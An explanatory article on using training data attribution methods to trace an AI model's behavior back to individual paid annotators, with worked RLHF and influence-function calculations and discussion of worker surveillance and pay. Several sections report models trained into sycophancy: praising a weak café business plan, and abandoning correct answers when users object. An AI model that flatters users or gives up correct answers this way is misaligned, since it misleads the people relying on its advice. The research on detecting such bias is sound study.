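# Tracing AI model behavior to individual data workers: accountability, monitoring and pay

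## How human judgments enter an AI model, and what it means to trace behavior to a worker

Companies that build chatbots and other AI models train them partly on the judgments of paid workers, usually hired through a contractor. These data workers write sample answers, pick the better of two answers, list what a good answer must contain, and check each other's work. Those who label or rate are called annotators. When a model flatters its users or gives bad advice, an engineer may want to know which training examples led to that behavior. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed. Whoever pays the workers has to keep some record of who did what, so an engineer could, in principle, use these estimates to trace a model's behavior through human-made examples to an individual worker.

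Tracing a model's behavior to a worker might reveal a saboteur, a badly written instruction, or an annotator whose good judgment deserves better pay. It might also increase surveillance of people who already have little job security. The outcome depends largely on how a single judgment enters the model.

### From one choice to a model's behavior

Most human ratings enter a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people prefer. The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

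Suppose a user asks a model whether a business plan for a café is ready to show to a bank. The model produces two answers. Answer A praises the idea and says yes, while answer B points out that the plan leaves out the rent. An annotator reads both and picks A, a choice known as a preference label.

Some early projects let annotators show how strongly they preferred one response, on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training, which discarded the strength of the preference. The label also shows only which response the annotator preferred, and both could be wrong.

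The developer then trains a reward model on many such labels. This is typically a language model with an extra layer at the end, which turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score. To connect scores with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

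$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and only the difference between the scores matters.

Suppose the half-trained reward model scores the flattering answer, A, at 0.4 and the critical one, B, at 1.2. The formula then gives A a 31% chance of being the preferred answer, but the annotator chose A. Training reduces a penalty called the loss, which Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, write as the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the annotator made. Here the loss is about 1.17; had the annotator chosen B, it would have been 0.37. To reduce it, the training algorithm raises A's score relative to B's. The strength of this push on the score difference is one minus the probability of the annotator's choice, so it is 0.69 for choosing A and would have been 0.31 for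 choosing B. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore has more influence than one that agrees with them, whether the annotator was careless or noticed something everybody else missed.

In the last step, the main model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to raise its scores. If enough annotators favored praise, the finished model will praise weak business plans. The café label affects the main model only through its small effect on the scores, alongside thousands of other labels (Min and colleagues used 15,000 in each of their training sets, which is small by commercial standards).

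### Who does the work, and for whom

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* divides the workforce into people who label generic material and subject experts, such as doctors who label medical data. Generic work has long gone through crowd platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone can post a small task and set a price, and through labeling-only platforms like Remotasks. Outsourcing firms manage another part of it, as AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes. Expert work has become a business of its own, and bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers between professionals and AI developers, at rates that reach $150 an hour or more. Privacy International reports that Kenyan annotators earned as little as $2.

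Data workers' backgrounds vary, as does their pay. bianet found laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent advanced-degree graduates among them. A survey in Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a report for the vendor Scale AI, included students, caregivers and the self-employed; 91% of respondents gave flexibility as a reason for doing the work.

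A vendor, the platform or outsourcing firm that recruits, manages and pays workers, operates between the AI developer (the client) and the worker. The client and vendor agree on written instructions, which are often long and cover many unusual cases. Lambert gives the example of a small contract worth about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The client discards much of the early batches while both sides work out what they want, and some of the data it buys is never used in a final model.

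Some data workers do not know which company they are working for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor hired her and put her in a chat channel with several hundred others. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and her managers referred only to "the client". Privacy International similarly reports that Remotasks workers in Kenya did not know that Scale AI owned the platform and worked on projects with code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst".

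The number of people who do this work is hard to pin down because vendors count differently. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in a funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that the company's network has more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, and 凤凰网 gives 30,000 as the number working in a week. That is 0.6% of five million, so the larger figure cannot be the number working at any one time. The reported daily pay is roughly consistent with Mercor's revenue, which was $614 million in the first half of 2026 according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), based on a financial document reported on by the news outlet The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from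 developers of AI models, and about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. At June's annual rate of $2 billion, contractors would receive about $3.7 million a day.

Outlier, which Scale AI runs, has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, which the privacy group noyb published in October 2026 when it filed five complaints against the company. That number, too, probably includes many people who signed up and rarely work. Turnover matters more than the total for tracing. Katya's first project stopped after two days and never resumed, and a client who found a problem in its data months later would be looking for workers who had already left.

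### How much of the feedback still comes from people

As of 2026, other AI models supply much of the feedback that annotators once gave, largely because they cost less. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the same judgment from an AI model at less than a cent. AI has replaced people most in writing example answers, where strong models now outdo most human writers at scale. Academic studies find that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading developers still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. In testing, AI judges do most of the scoring, while people still create the tests and the reference answers. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact mix of human and AI feedback in the latest models.

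Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, is an early and influential form of AI feedback. People write a set of principles, and a model then decides which of two answers fits them better. Training proceeds as in ordinary RLHF, except that no annotator chose between the answers.

Since late 2024 developers have also used rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt. For a request to suggest five mysterious artifacts for a museum exhibit, one line might require exactly five artifacts, and another might require that each come from a different culture. An AI judge checks an answer line by line, and the result becomes the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts and an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The AI judge cost about $12 for the whole training run. The average score on the training prompts rose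 from 0.774 to 0.825, then slipped back. The model gave eight answers per prompt in each of five passes through the data, so the judge applied each criterion in the training set to about 40 answers. A person who curates one criterion can therefore have a wider effect on training than a person who makes one comparison.

Models have begun to write the checklists as well. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds new criteria during training by comparing pairs of the model's answers, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from preference labels instead. For each labeled pair, a model drafts five candidate rubrics, and a checking step revises or discards any that would not lead back to the original label, so the AI-written rubrics still reflect the annotator's choice.

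The vendors are still in business despite all this. Mercor's revenue grew 70% in a year, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is looking for clients among Chinese developers. But the work has changed. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that people seed progress at the frontier and synthetic data scales it up. Katya's job fits that description, because she writes the standard rather than applying it.

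So tracing behavior to people can explain only part of what a modern model does, and probably a shrinking part. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. If that is right, an engineer who finds the same fault throughout a model's answers has reason to suspect the AI judge or the written instructions before any one annotator.

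### The four links

To say "this worker caused this behavior", and to mean it as blame or credit, is to make four claims at once.

Tracing a model's behavior to a worker requires tracing it to a training example. Influence functions, one family of attribution methods, estimate how the model would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. An influential label is not necessarily wrong. Min and colleagues had people re-examine 100 labels that their method had flagged in a public dataset, and the reviewers judged 47 of them wrong.

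The next step is to trace the example to a worker's account. For a single preference label, checking the vendor's logs may be enough, provided the client kept the vendor's worker codes when it combined this data with data from elsewhere. An item like Katya's is harder to trace. One person wrote the question and the checklist, another reviewed them, and perhaps a third rewrote a line, but the log may name only one of them.

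An account doesn't always identify the person who did the work, because two people can share a login or someone can sell one. Vendors try to prevent this with identity checks, including biometric verification at Outlier, which is among the things noyb is complaining about.

The last step is to decide whether the worker was at fault, which no log can settle. The annotator who preferred the flattering answer about the café may have been rushing, or she may have correctly followed instructions to reward an encouraging tone. She may not have known that the model would advise real people about real loans. The question may also have had no correct answer; the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer". A worker is at fault only if she fell short of a standard that she knew and could have met. She can also be at fault without affecting the model,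 for example if she labels carelessly but the client throws the batch away.

The claim depends on all four links, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each link independently had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

How many links a company needs depends on whether it wants to make a worker answerable or liable. A worker is answerable if she has to explain what she did, and liable if she has to pay or be punished for it. To ask an annotator why she chose answer A, a vendor needs the example and the account, but not her name, because it can send the question through the platform. Her reply may well reveal a bad instruction. Making her liable is fair only if all four links hold. For a freelance worker, liability rarely means a lawsuit and usually means a withheld payment or deactivation, which is the loss of access to paid tasks. A vendor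 can impose either penalty without ever asking her to explain her answer.

### Whether any company does this

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or vendor is publicly known to have used influence scores to pay, discipline or dismiss a named data worker. This is only limited evidence that none has done so, because a company that did would have little reason to announce it. Privacy International also reports that vendors warn workers against revealing much about their projects, and Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

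The research does not fill the gap. Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores could help a poor labeler imitate an expert, but they simulated both the labeler and the expert using an existing dataset, and nobody's pay depended on the result.

The closest commercial examples come from blockchain companies. OpenLedger's *Data Attribution Pipeline* describes a system that scores the influence of contributors' datasets on a model's outputs and pays them tokens in proportion. Contributors lose part of a deposit if their data is flagged as biased, redundant or adversarial, and repeated penalties reduce their future rewards. The Block's *Polychain-backed OpenLedger launches OPEN mainnet for AI data attribution and creator payments* reports the network's launch and lists automated payouts among its features. Vana's *Model influence functions measuring data quality* proposes a similar reward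 scheme. These are the companies' own descriptions of how payment should work, and do not show that actual payments have followed influence. They also concern people who bring their own data to a marketplace, rather than annotators who carry out a client's instructions.

Vendors already use identity checks and monitoring software. Paying or dismissing annotators by influence score is only a possibility, but it may not be much harder to do. Computing an influence score requires the model, which the client holds, while the vendor holds the workers' names. A column of pseudonymous worker IDs, codes that link all of one worker's labels without showing who the worker is, would be enough to match scores to names.

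## Estimating which examples, and whose, shaped a behavior

The most reliable way to learn how one preference label affected a model is to delete the label, train the model again and compare the two versions. Doing this for each of 15,000 labels would take 15,000 training runs, which would be too expensive. Influence functions avoid the retraining by using the finished model to estimate each label's effect. Statisticians introduced them in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on a result.

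### What changes if one label counts slightly more

The calculation is easiest to follow in a reward model small enough to retrain by hand. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, θ, which it adds to the score of any flattering answer. Ten annotators each compare a flattering answer with a critical one, and four prefer the flattering one. The θ that best fits these ten labels is about −0.41, a penalty that gives the flattering answer a 40% chance of being preferred.

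Each of the four flattering labels has a gradient, the slope of its loss as θ rises, of −0.6, so a higher θ would fit it better. In the trained model, the slopes of all ten losses cancel out, so the average loss has zero slope. Giving one flattering label extra weight ε adds −0.6ε to that slope, and θ has to rise to bring it back to zero. The curvature of the average loss determines how far θ rises. Here it is 0.24, so θ rises by 0.6ε/0.24, or 2.5ε.

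Whether that is good or bad depends on a validation set, which contains examples that represent good or bad behavior. Here the set is a single pair in which an expert chose the critical answer. The loss on that pair rises by 0.4 for each unit of θ, so it rises by 0.4 × 2.5ε = 1.0ε. The flattering label's influence score is therefore +1.0, where positive means harmful. The same steps give −0.67 for a label marking the critical answer as better.

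Deleting one of the ten labels is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/10. The score predicts that deleting one flattering label would lower the validation loss by 0.100. Retraining on the other nine lowers it by 0.105.

A real model has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, but the steps are the same. Min and colleagues write the influence of training example $i$ on the validation loss as

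$$\mathcal{I}(i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

$\nabla \ell_i$ lists the slopes of the loss on example $i$, one for each parameter, and $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ lists them for the loss on the validation set. $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of curvatures with a row and a column for every parameter. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, replaces the division by 0.24.

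The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of large neural networks, so their influence scores are less accurate than the toy example suggests. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of deleting or reweighting the examples.

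### Making the calculation affordable

The obstacle is the size of the Hessian. Min and colleagues adjusted only a small add-on to an eight-billion-parameter model, but the add-on still had about 42 million parameters. Its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and take some 7,000 terabytes to store, even before any attempt to invert it.

Min and colleagues therefore used DataInf, an approximation from 2024. It builds one simple matrix from each training example's gradient, inverts each of those separately, and averages the results:

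$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_j v_j^{\top}}{\lambda + v_j^{\top} v_j}\right)$$

where $v_j$ is the gradient of example $j$, $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. The average of inverses is not the inverse of the average (for 1 and 3, the first is 0.67 and the second 0.5), so this introduces an error. In return, the huge matrix disappears and only dot products between gradients remain, each of which measures how far two gradients point the same way. The worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Nobody can measure the actual error in a large language model, because that would require the exact calculation.

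Storage is also a problem, because the gradients for 100,000 preference labels, at 160 megabytes each, would fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient by shuffling its 42 million numbers, flipping their signs at random, sorting them into 65,536 bins and keeping only the total of each bin. This barely changes the dot products and reduces the storage to 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression.

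This split in computing time matters for oversight of workers because a client that keeps the compressed gradients spends the eleven hours only once. When a new complaint about the model comes in, the client needs gradients only for a new validation set, and could then take just minutes to rescore every label it ever bought.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids the Hessian in a different way. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) separates methods that approximate the inverse Hessian from those, like TracIn, that leave it out. TracIn follows the training run itself. Each time training uses an example, it moves the parameters a little, and the product of the example's gradient and the validation gradient shows whether that move helped or hurt. TracIn adds up these products over saved copies of the model:

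$$T(i) = -\sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The usual definition has no minus sign; it is included here so that a positive score still indicates a harmful example. In the toy model, starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, one step on a flattering label raises θ by 0.05 and the validation loss by about 0.025.

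TracIn estimates what an example did during one particular training run, while an influence function estimates how the finished model would change if the examples were weighted slightly differently and the model converged again. TracIn requires saving checkpoints during training and computing gradients at each one. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, rule out methods that need several checkpoints as infeasible for language models of the size they study.

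### Finding planted bias in preference labels

To test whether influence scores could find bad labels, Min and colleagues planted some in a set of 15,000 preference labels from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful of two AI answers. They used the set to train a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on a single graphics card. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels (about 980) so that the longer answer won. In the other, they flipped 4.17% (about 630) so that the more flattering answer won, using flattery ratings from two AI models.

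The validation set for length held 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was shorter. The one for flattery held only 171, in which the better answer was less flattering. The researchers then ranked the training labels by influence and checked how many of the planted labels ranked highest.

The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random flipped label ranks above a random unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Four simpler scores, based on how unusual a label looked or on the reward model's uncertainty about it, reached about 0.6. The researchers also showed GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro the pairs and asked which answer was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores detected 5.3% more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For flattery, the margins were 14.8%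 and 11.9%.

Those chatbots are old, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could do by reading the labels. The gap between length and flattery is more likely to last, because length can be measured by counting words, while judging whether an answer flatters requires knowing what the user said and whether the praise was deserved.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, so the check on unaltered data matters more. Of the 100 original Anthropic-HH labels flagged as most harmful by their scores against the concise validation set, reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 a tie. Among 100 labels picked at random, 13 were wrong, 69 correct and 18 a tie. A flagged label was thus more than three times as likely to be wrong as a random one, which is a good reason to reread it but not to punish anyone for it.

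The paper's simulation of a poor labeler learning from an expert is closer to managing a worker. The expert, Alice, can label only 432 pairs, while the novice, Bob, labels 8,218. Both score an answer with a weighted sum of real people's ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they use different weights. Alice subtracts 0.33 for each point of verbosity, while one of the five versions of Bob adds 3. At the start, Bob agrees with Alice on about 73% of pairs.

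The researchers used Alice's pairs as the validation set to find which of Bob's labels helped and which hurt. An algorithm then adjusted Bob's weights to favor the helpful kind. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. Because a large improvement in Bob's labeling produced only a small one in the model, a model's behavior may be a poor basis for judging a worker.

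Bob is also very easy to teach. He sees the quality of each answer exactly as Alice does, differing only in priorities, and he takes in thousands of influence scores at once. Min and colleagues acknowledge both points. They leave experiments with several labelers, and with real people learning from the scores, to future work.

### Attribution at each stage of training

Human judgments also enter training at points other than the reward model. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned three Pythia models and Llama-7B to imitate the chosen answers. They then trained the fine-tuned models further with two alternative methods. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model.

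Averaged over the models and both methods, training on about 100,000 general-purpose preference labels improved performance on a test of moral judgment by 31%, but it also increased agreement with stereotypes by 150%, reduced truthfulness by 25% and increased leaks of private information by 12%. Comparing the models before and after each stage showed that fine-tuning caused most of the drop in truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping. The privacy leaks came mainly from the later stage.

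To connect these changes to examples, Li and colleagues applied DataInf at each stage with that stage's loss: next-word prediction on the chosen answer for fine-tuning, the Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model, and the preference loss for DPO. They divided each example's score by the largest score in the dataset and averaged the results into a contribution score between −1 and 1. A low average often meant that a few examples drove most of the change. As a check, they picked out examples they thought were harmful, and the scores mostly matched their judgments. This is weak evidence because they did not retrain without those examples.

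The staged approach shows that blame can be hard to assign, because the same annotation can help one stage of training and harm another. In this dataset, an annotator's choice between two AI-written answers is used twice. The model imitates the chosen answer during fine-tuning, and the reward model learns from the pair. An automatic toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. An annotator who correctly picked the milder of two toxic answers gave the reward model a useful comparison but also gave the model a toxic answer to imitate.

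Li and colleagues could trace a label's effect on the reward model's scores, but not through the reinforcement learning (PPO) that then produces the finished model. During PPO, the model trains on answers it has just written, so a small change early on alters what it later writes and learns from. *RL-IF* (2026) addresses this problem, noting that most attribution methods assume a fixed set of training data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) computes an influence score for each answer the model generates during PPO and uses the scores to filter out faulty reasoning. Because the model wrote those answers, a client would still have to trace their rewards back through the reward model to reach an annotator.

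### Tying examples to features inside the model

Influence scores are often high for examples that only resemble the validation set superficially. If a validation pair mentions a café, labels about cafés may rank highest whether or not they involve flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple word matching rivaled influence methods at tracing facts to their sources.

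Their remedy uses the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, and researchers can find directions in those numbers that correspond to a trait such as flattery. Kowal and colleagues replace the slope of the validation loss with the slope of the activity along such a direction. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait, rather than how much it changes the odds of particular words.

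They tested this on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained, for example, bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models much less "evil" or flattering, according to an AI judge. A shortcut skips the gradients and only checks how strongly an example activates the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, and often did about as well.

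In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) link training examples to individual model components. They studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in small Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters. When they withheld the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, the heads formed later. Repeating those examples made the heads form earlier, and doing the same with random examples had no such effect. Because they retrained the models, their evidence is stronger than that in most attribution papers.

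But the heads eventually reached about the same strength either way. The influential examples affected when the ability appeared, but the data as a whole ensured that it would. If other behaviors work like this, a worker could have a high influence score for something the model would have learned without her examples.

An example can also have effects that its writer could not have foreseen. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how 200 training examples affected which requests a small Llama model refuses. They summarized the model's refusals as a weighted sum of 75 internal features and simulated one training step on each example. One example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. As expected, it tied violent scenes more closely to refusal. But it also tied requests about religious and ethnic groups more closely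 to refusal, and made the model slightly more permissive on copyright questions.

These are effects on a rough summary, whose predictions of whether the model will refuse are right only 64% to 70% of the time. The researchers still used it to filter the training examples. Fine-tuning on all 200 examples gave 79.5% accuracy on a test of when to refuse. Removing suspicious examples automatically gave 80.0%, and removing those that a person had reviewed and found misdirected gave 84.0%. The original model, without fine-tuning, scored 85.0%. The researchers did not try removing the same number of examples at random, so some of the gain from filtering may come from having fewer examples.

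### From examples to workers

Once every example has an influence score and a pseudonymous worker ID, scoring the workers is simple arithmetic. For a worker $w$ with $n_w$ examples, the worker-level score can be a sum or a mean:

$$S_w = \sum_{i \in w} \mathcal{I}(i) \qquad\qquad M_w = \frac{S_w}{n_w}$$

Ranking annotators by the sum of their labels' influence can give the opposite order from ranking them by the mean. Suppose one annotator made 400 labels with an average influence of +0.002, and another made 40 with an average of +0.01, where positive means harmful. The sums are 0.8 and 0.4, so the first annotator looks twice as harmful by the sum, while the second looks five times as harmful by the mean.

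The sum of the scores for a worker's labels approximates the effect of removing all of them, which is useful for repairing a model. It is a bad way to judge the worker, because someone whose labels are slightly worse than neutral will look worse the more she works. The mean describes her typical label, so it suits decisions about her training or instructions, but it is based on less evidence for workers who have labeled little. Both measures can miss a worker whose very good and very bad labels cancel out.

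Adding up scores is also inaccurate when labels reinforce each other. In the toy model, suppose three of the four flattering labels came from the same annotator. Their scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.30 in validation loss if all three are deleted, but retraining without them lowers it by 0.36. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports that a group of related examples often has much more influence than the sum of its members. Deleting one label changes little while similar ones remain, so when several annotators share a bad habit, each one's score partly misses its effect.

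*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) derives the influence of a whole group of examples by giving them all extra weight at once. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds terms for how pairs of examples interact.

Few studies have grouped examples by the people who made them. The most direct is *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019), which used MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. For each pair, one of 380 crowdworkers was given a sentence and wrote another that agreed with it, contradicted it or was neutral towards it. The researchers added up the estimated influence of each worker's examples to predict the effect of removing them. They then removed each worker's examples in turn, retrained the model and compared the actual effect with the prediction.

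The two rankings of workers matched well, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 across different kinds of text (1 would be a perfect match). The number of examples a worker had written did not predict her influence. This is the best evidence so far that worker-level scores can measure something real, but it comes from a simple statistical model that was right about half the time on a task with three possible answers. Koh and colleagues could retrain it 380 times because it was so small. They also show that predicted and actual effects need not match in general, and leave open whether they do for neural networks.

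*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) used the mean instead. The workers were staff at a child-abuse hotline who decided which calls to investigate, and only one of them had assessed each call. The researchers trained a model to predict these decisions. For each prediction, they estimated how much it would change if one person's past decisions counted for more, then divided by the number of cases that person had handled. If a prediction depended mainly on one or two people's decisions, the researchers did not treat it as a consensus among the staff.

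The purpose was to learn where experts agree, and a high score did not mean that anyone had done badly. A high score might have nothing to do with how well a person works, because hotline staff on night and weekend shifts may get different calls than their colleagues do. Similarly, an annotator who receives only medical questions will have a large influence on how a model answers them, however well or badly she labels.

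*Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares simulated image annotators, five of whom mislabel 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of images. It uses an average of per-example scores as a baseline and concludes that methods designed to value individual examples are unsuitable for valuing an annotator's whole output. Proposals to pay people by influence, such as *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (2019), also depend on valuing individual examples. None of these studies covers the case that matters most here, a large language model trained on preference labels from many identified annotators.

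### Whoever picks the validation set decides what counts as harm

In the toy model, the flattering label was harmful because the expert in the validation pair preferred criticism. If that expert is replaced with one who prefers encouragement, the flattering label's score changes from +1.0 to −1.5 and a critical label's score changes from −0.67 to +1.0, even though the annotators, their labels and the trained model stay the same.

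Min and colleagues found that the choice of validation set affected how well influence scores detected length bias. A set of concise answers worked best, while a set that favored long answers and the full, unselected set both did worse. When they took the validation pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62, not far above guessing. As few as 50 well-chosen pairs were enough for accurate detection, so a set that one person could judge in perhaps an afternoon can set the standard for many thousands of labels.

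The same thing happened with real workers in the MultiNLI study. Most workers who improved the model on fiction and face-to-face conversation made it worse on travel guides and government documents, and vice versa. A manager who tested only on fiction would have rewarded many workers they would have dismissed after testing on travel guides.

Even if an internal feature replaces the validation set, somebody still has to choose the direction for "flattery" and decide that more of it is bad. The client is best placed to make those choices, and can make them long after the work is finished. If it asked for warmth in March and wants bluntness by June, it could score the March labels against June's validation set, and the annotators who had followed their instructions most faithfully would score worst.

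## How often tracing would blame the wrong worker

Even with a fair validation set, some of the annotators with the worst scores will have done nothing wrong. The number depends partly on the quality of the test and partly on how common the fault is.

### Rare faults

Suppose that 20 of a vendor's 1,000 annotators have a bias that makes a model flatter its users, and that a test based on worker-level scores flags 80% of the biased annotators and 5% of the rest. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them on real annotators. The test would flag 16 of the 20 biased annotators and 49 of the other 980, so about three in four of the 65 people flagged would be there by mistake.

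The test looks bad mainly because the bias is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 annotators had it, the same test would flag 160 of them and 40 others, so only one flag in five would be a mistake.

The nearest real result concerns labels rather than people. Min and colleagues flagged 100 labels, and reviewers found only 47 of them to be wrong. Those flags were right more often than the ones in the example, but wrong labels were also more common in that dataset, at 13% of a random sample, than biased annotators are in the example, at 2%. The real flag raised the odds that a label was wrong about sixfold, while the invented test raises the odds of bias sixteenfold. If 2% of annotators were biased, a flag only as strong as the real one would be right about one time in nine.

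The 13% also means that nearly every annotator has made mistakes. If errors fall evenly across annotators, someone who has made 20 labels has a 94% chance of having got at least one wrong. An engineer who suspects an annotator and looks for a bad label will almost always find one.

### A cause spread across all the data

Tracing works best when a few labels cause most of a behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they did not. The researchers measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to demands that the model correct itself. Training with DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs raised the rate from 12% to 32%.

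Nothing in the pairs looked like the cause. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The model did not wrongly give in to the user in any of those. Overall, the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones did.

The behavior came from the two AI models that wrote many of the answers. In 125,000 of the pairs, a large model wrote every chosen answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%.

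Blank and colleagues then tried to remove the cause with a method that scores each pair using the model's internal activity. In earlier work by other researchers, dropping the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had reduced a different fault by 63%. Blank and colleagues dropped 60,000, but the behavior did not decrease. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete over 70% of the data and still have the problem.

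No annotator was responsible for this, since the developers had chosen which models would write the answers. But if a client mixed such data with human labels and ranked its annotators by influence, one of them would still rank first.

The experiments tested one kind of sycophancy in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some faults are less spread out across the data. In an older preference dataset, Blank and colleagues selected a subset that made a model more sycophantic than a random subset did.

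Human labels can produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare 100 pairs of equally good answers, and each annotator has a 55% chance of choosing the more flattering answer in any pair. By chance, between 25 and 30 of them will choose it 65 times or more. They will look like the source of the problem, although they are no more biased than their colleagues, and dismissing them would leave the model as flattering as before.

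Adding up a worker's influence scores can also produce a large error. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* tested such sums on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of a dataset and a small model. The rank correlation between the sums and the effects of retraining was strong in the easiest case and near zero in the hardest. Correcting for how pairs of examples interact raised the correlation by up to 0.67. An annotator's labels probably resemble each other, because she works under the same instructions and often on the same topics, so her total may be among the less reliable.

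The same researchers also used influence to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 training examples for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for examples picked at random and 66.9 for examples chosen with corrected scores. A client that used uncorrected scores to decide whose work to keep could do worse than if it chose at random.

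Even an accurate group score may have little to do with the quality of the work. Koh and colleagues examined a medical dataset in which rules drawn from people's written explanations labeled the text automatically. A rule's influence on the model increased with the amount of text it labeled, but not with its accuracy. They also constructed artificial cases in which a group's summed influence had the opposite sign from a better estimate of its effect, so a helpful group would look harmful.

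### The model's own answers come in between

Reinforcement learning trains the main model on its own answers, which change as it trains. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that an influence score will be wrong if it ignores this loop, and that the error may grow exponentially over successive rounds of training.

Hu and colleagues solve this by studying one round of PPO at a time. At the start of each round, the model produces a batch of data that stays fixed until the round ends. They use a version of TracIn to score each record by its estimated influence on a target such as the model's expected reward. They then drop the harmful records, train on the rest and repeat the process in the next round.

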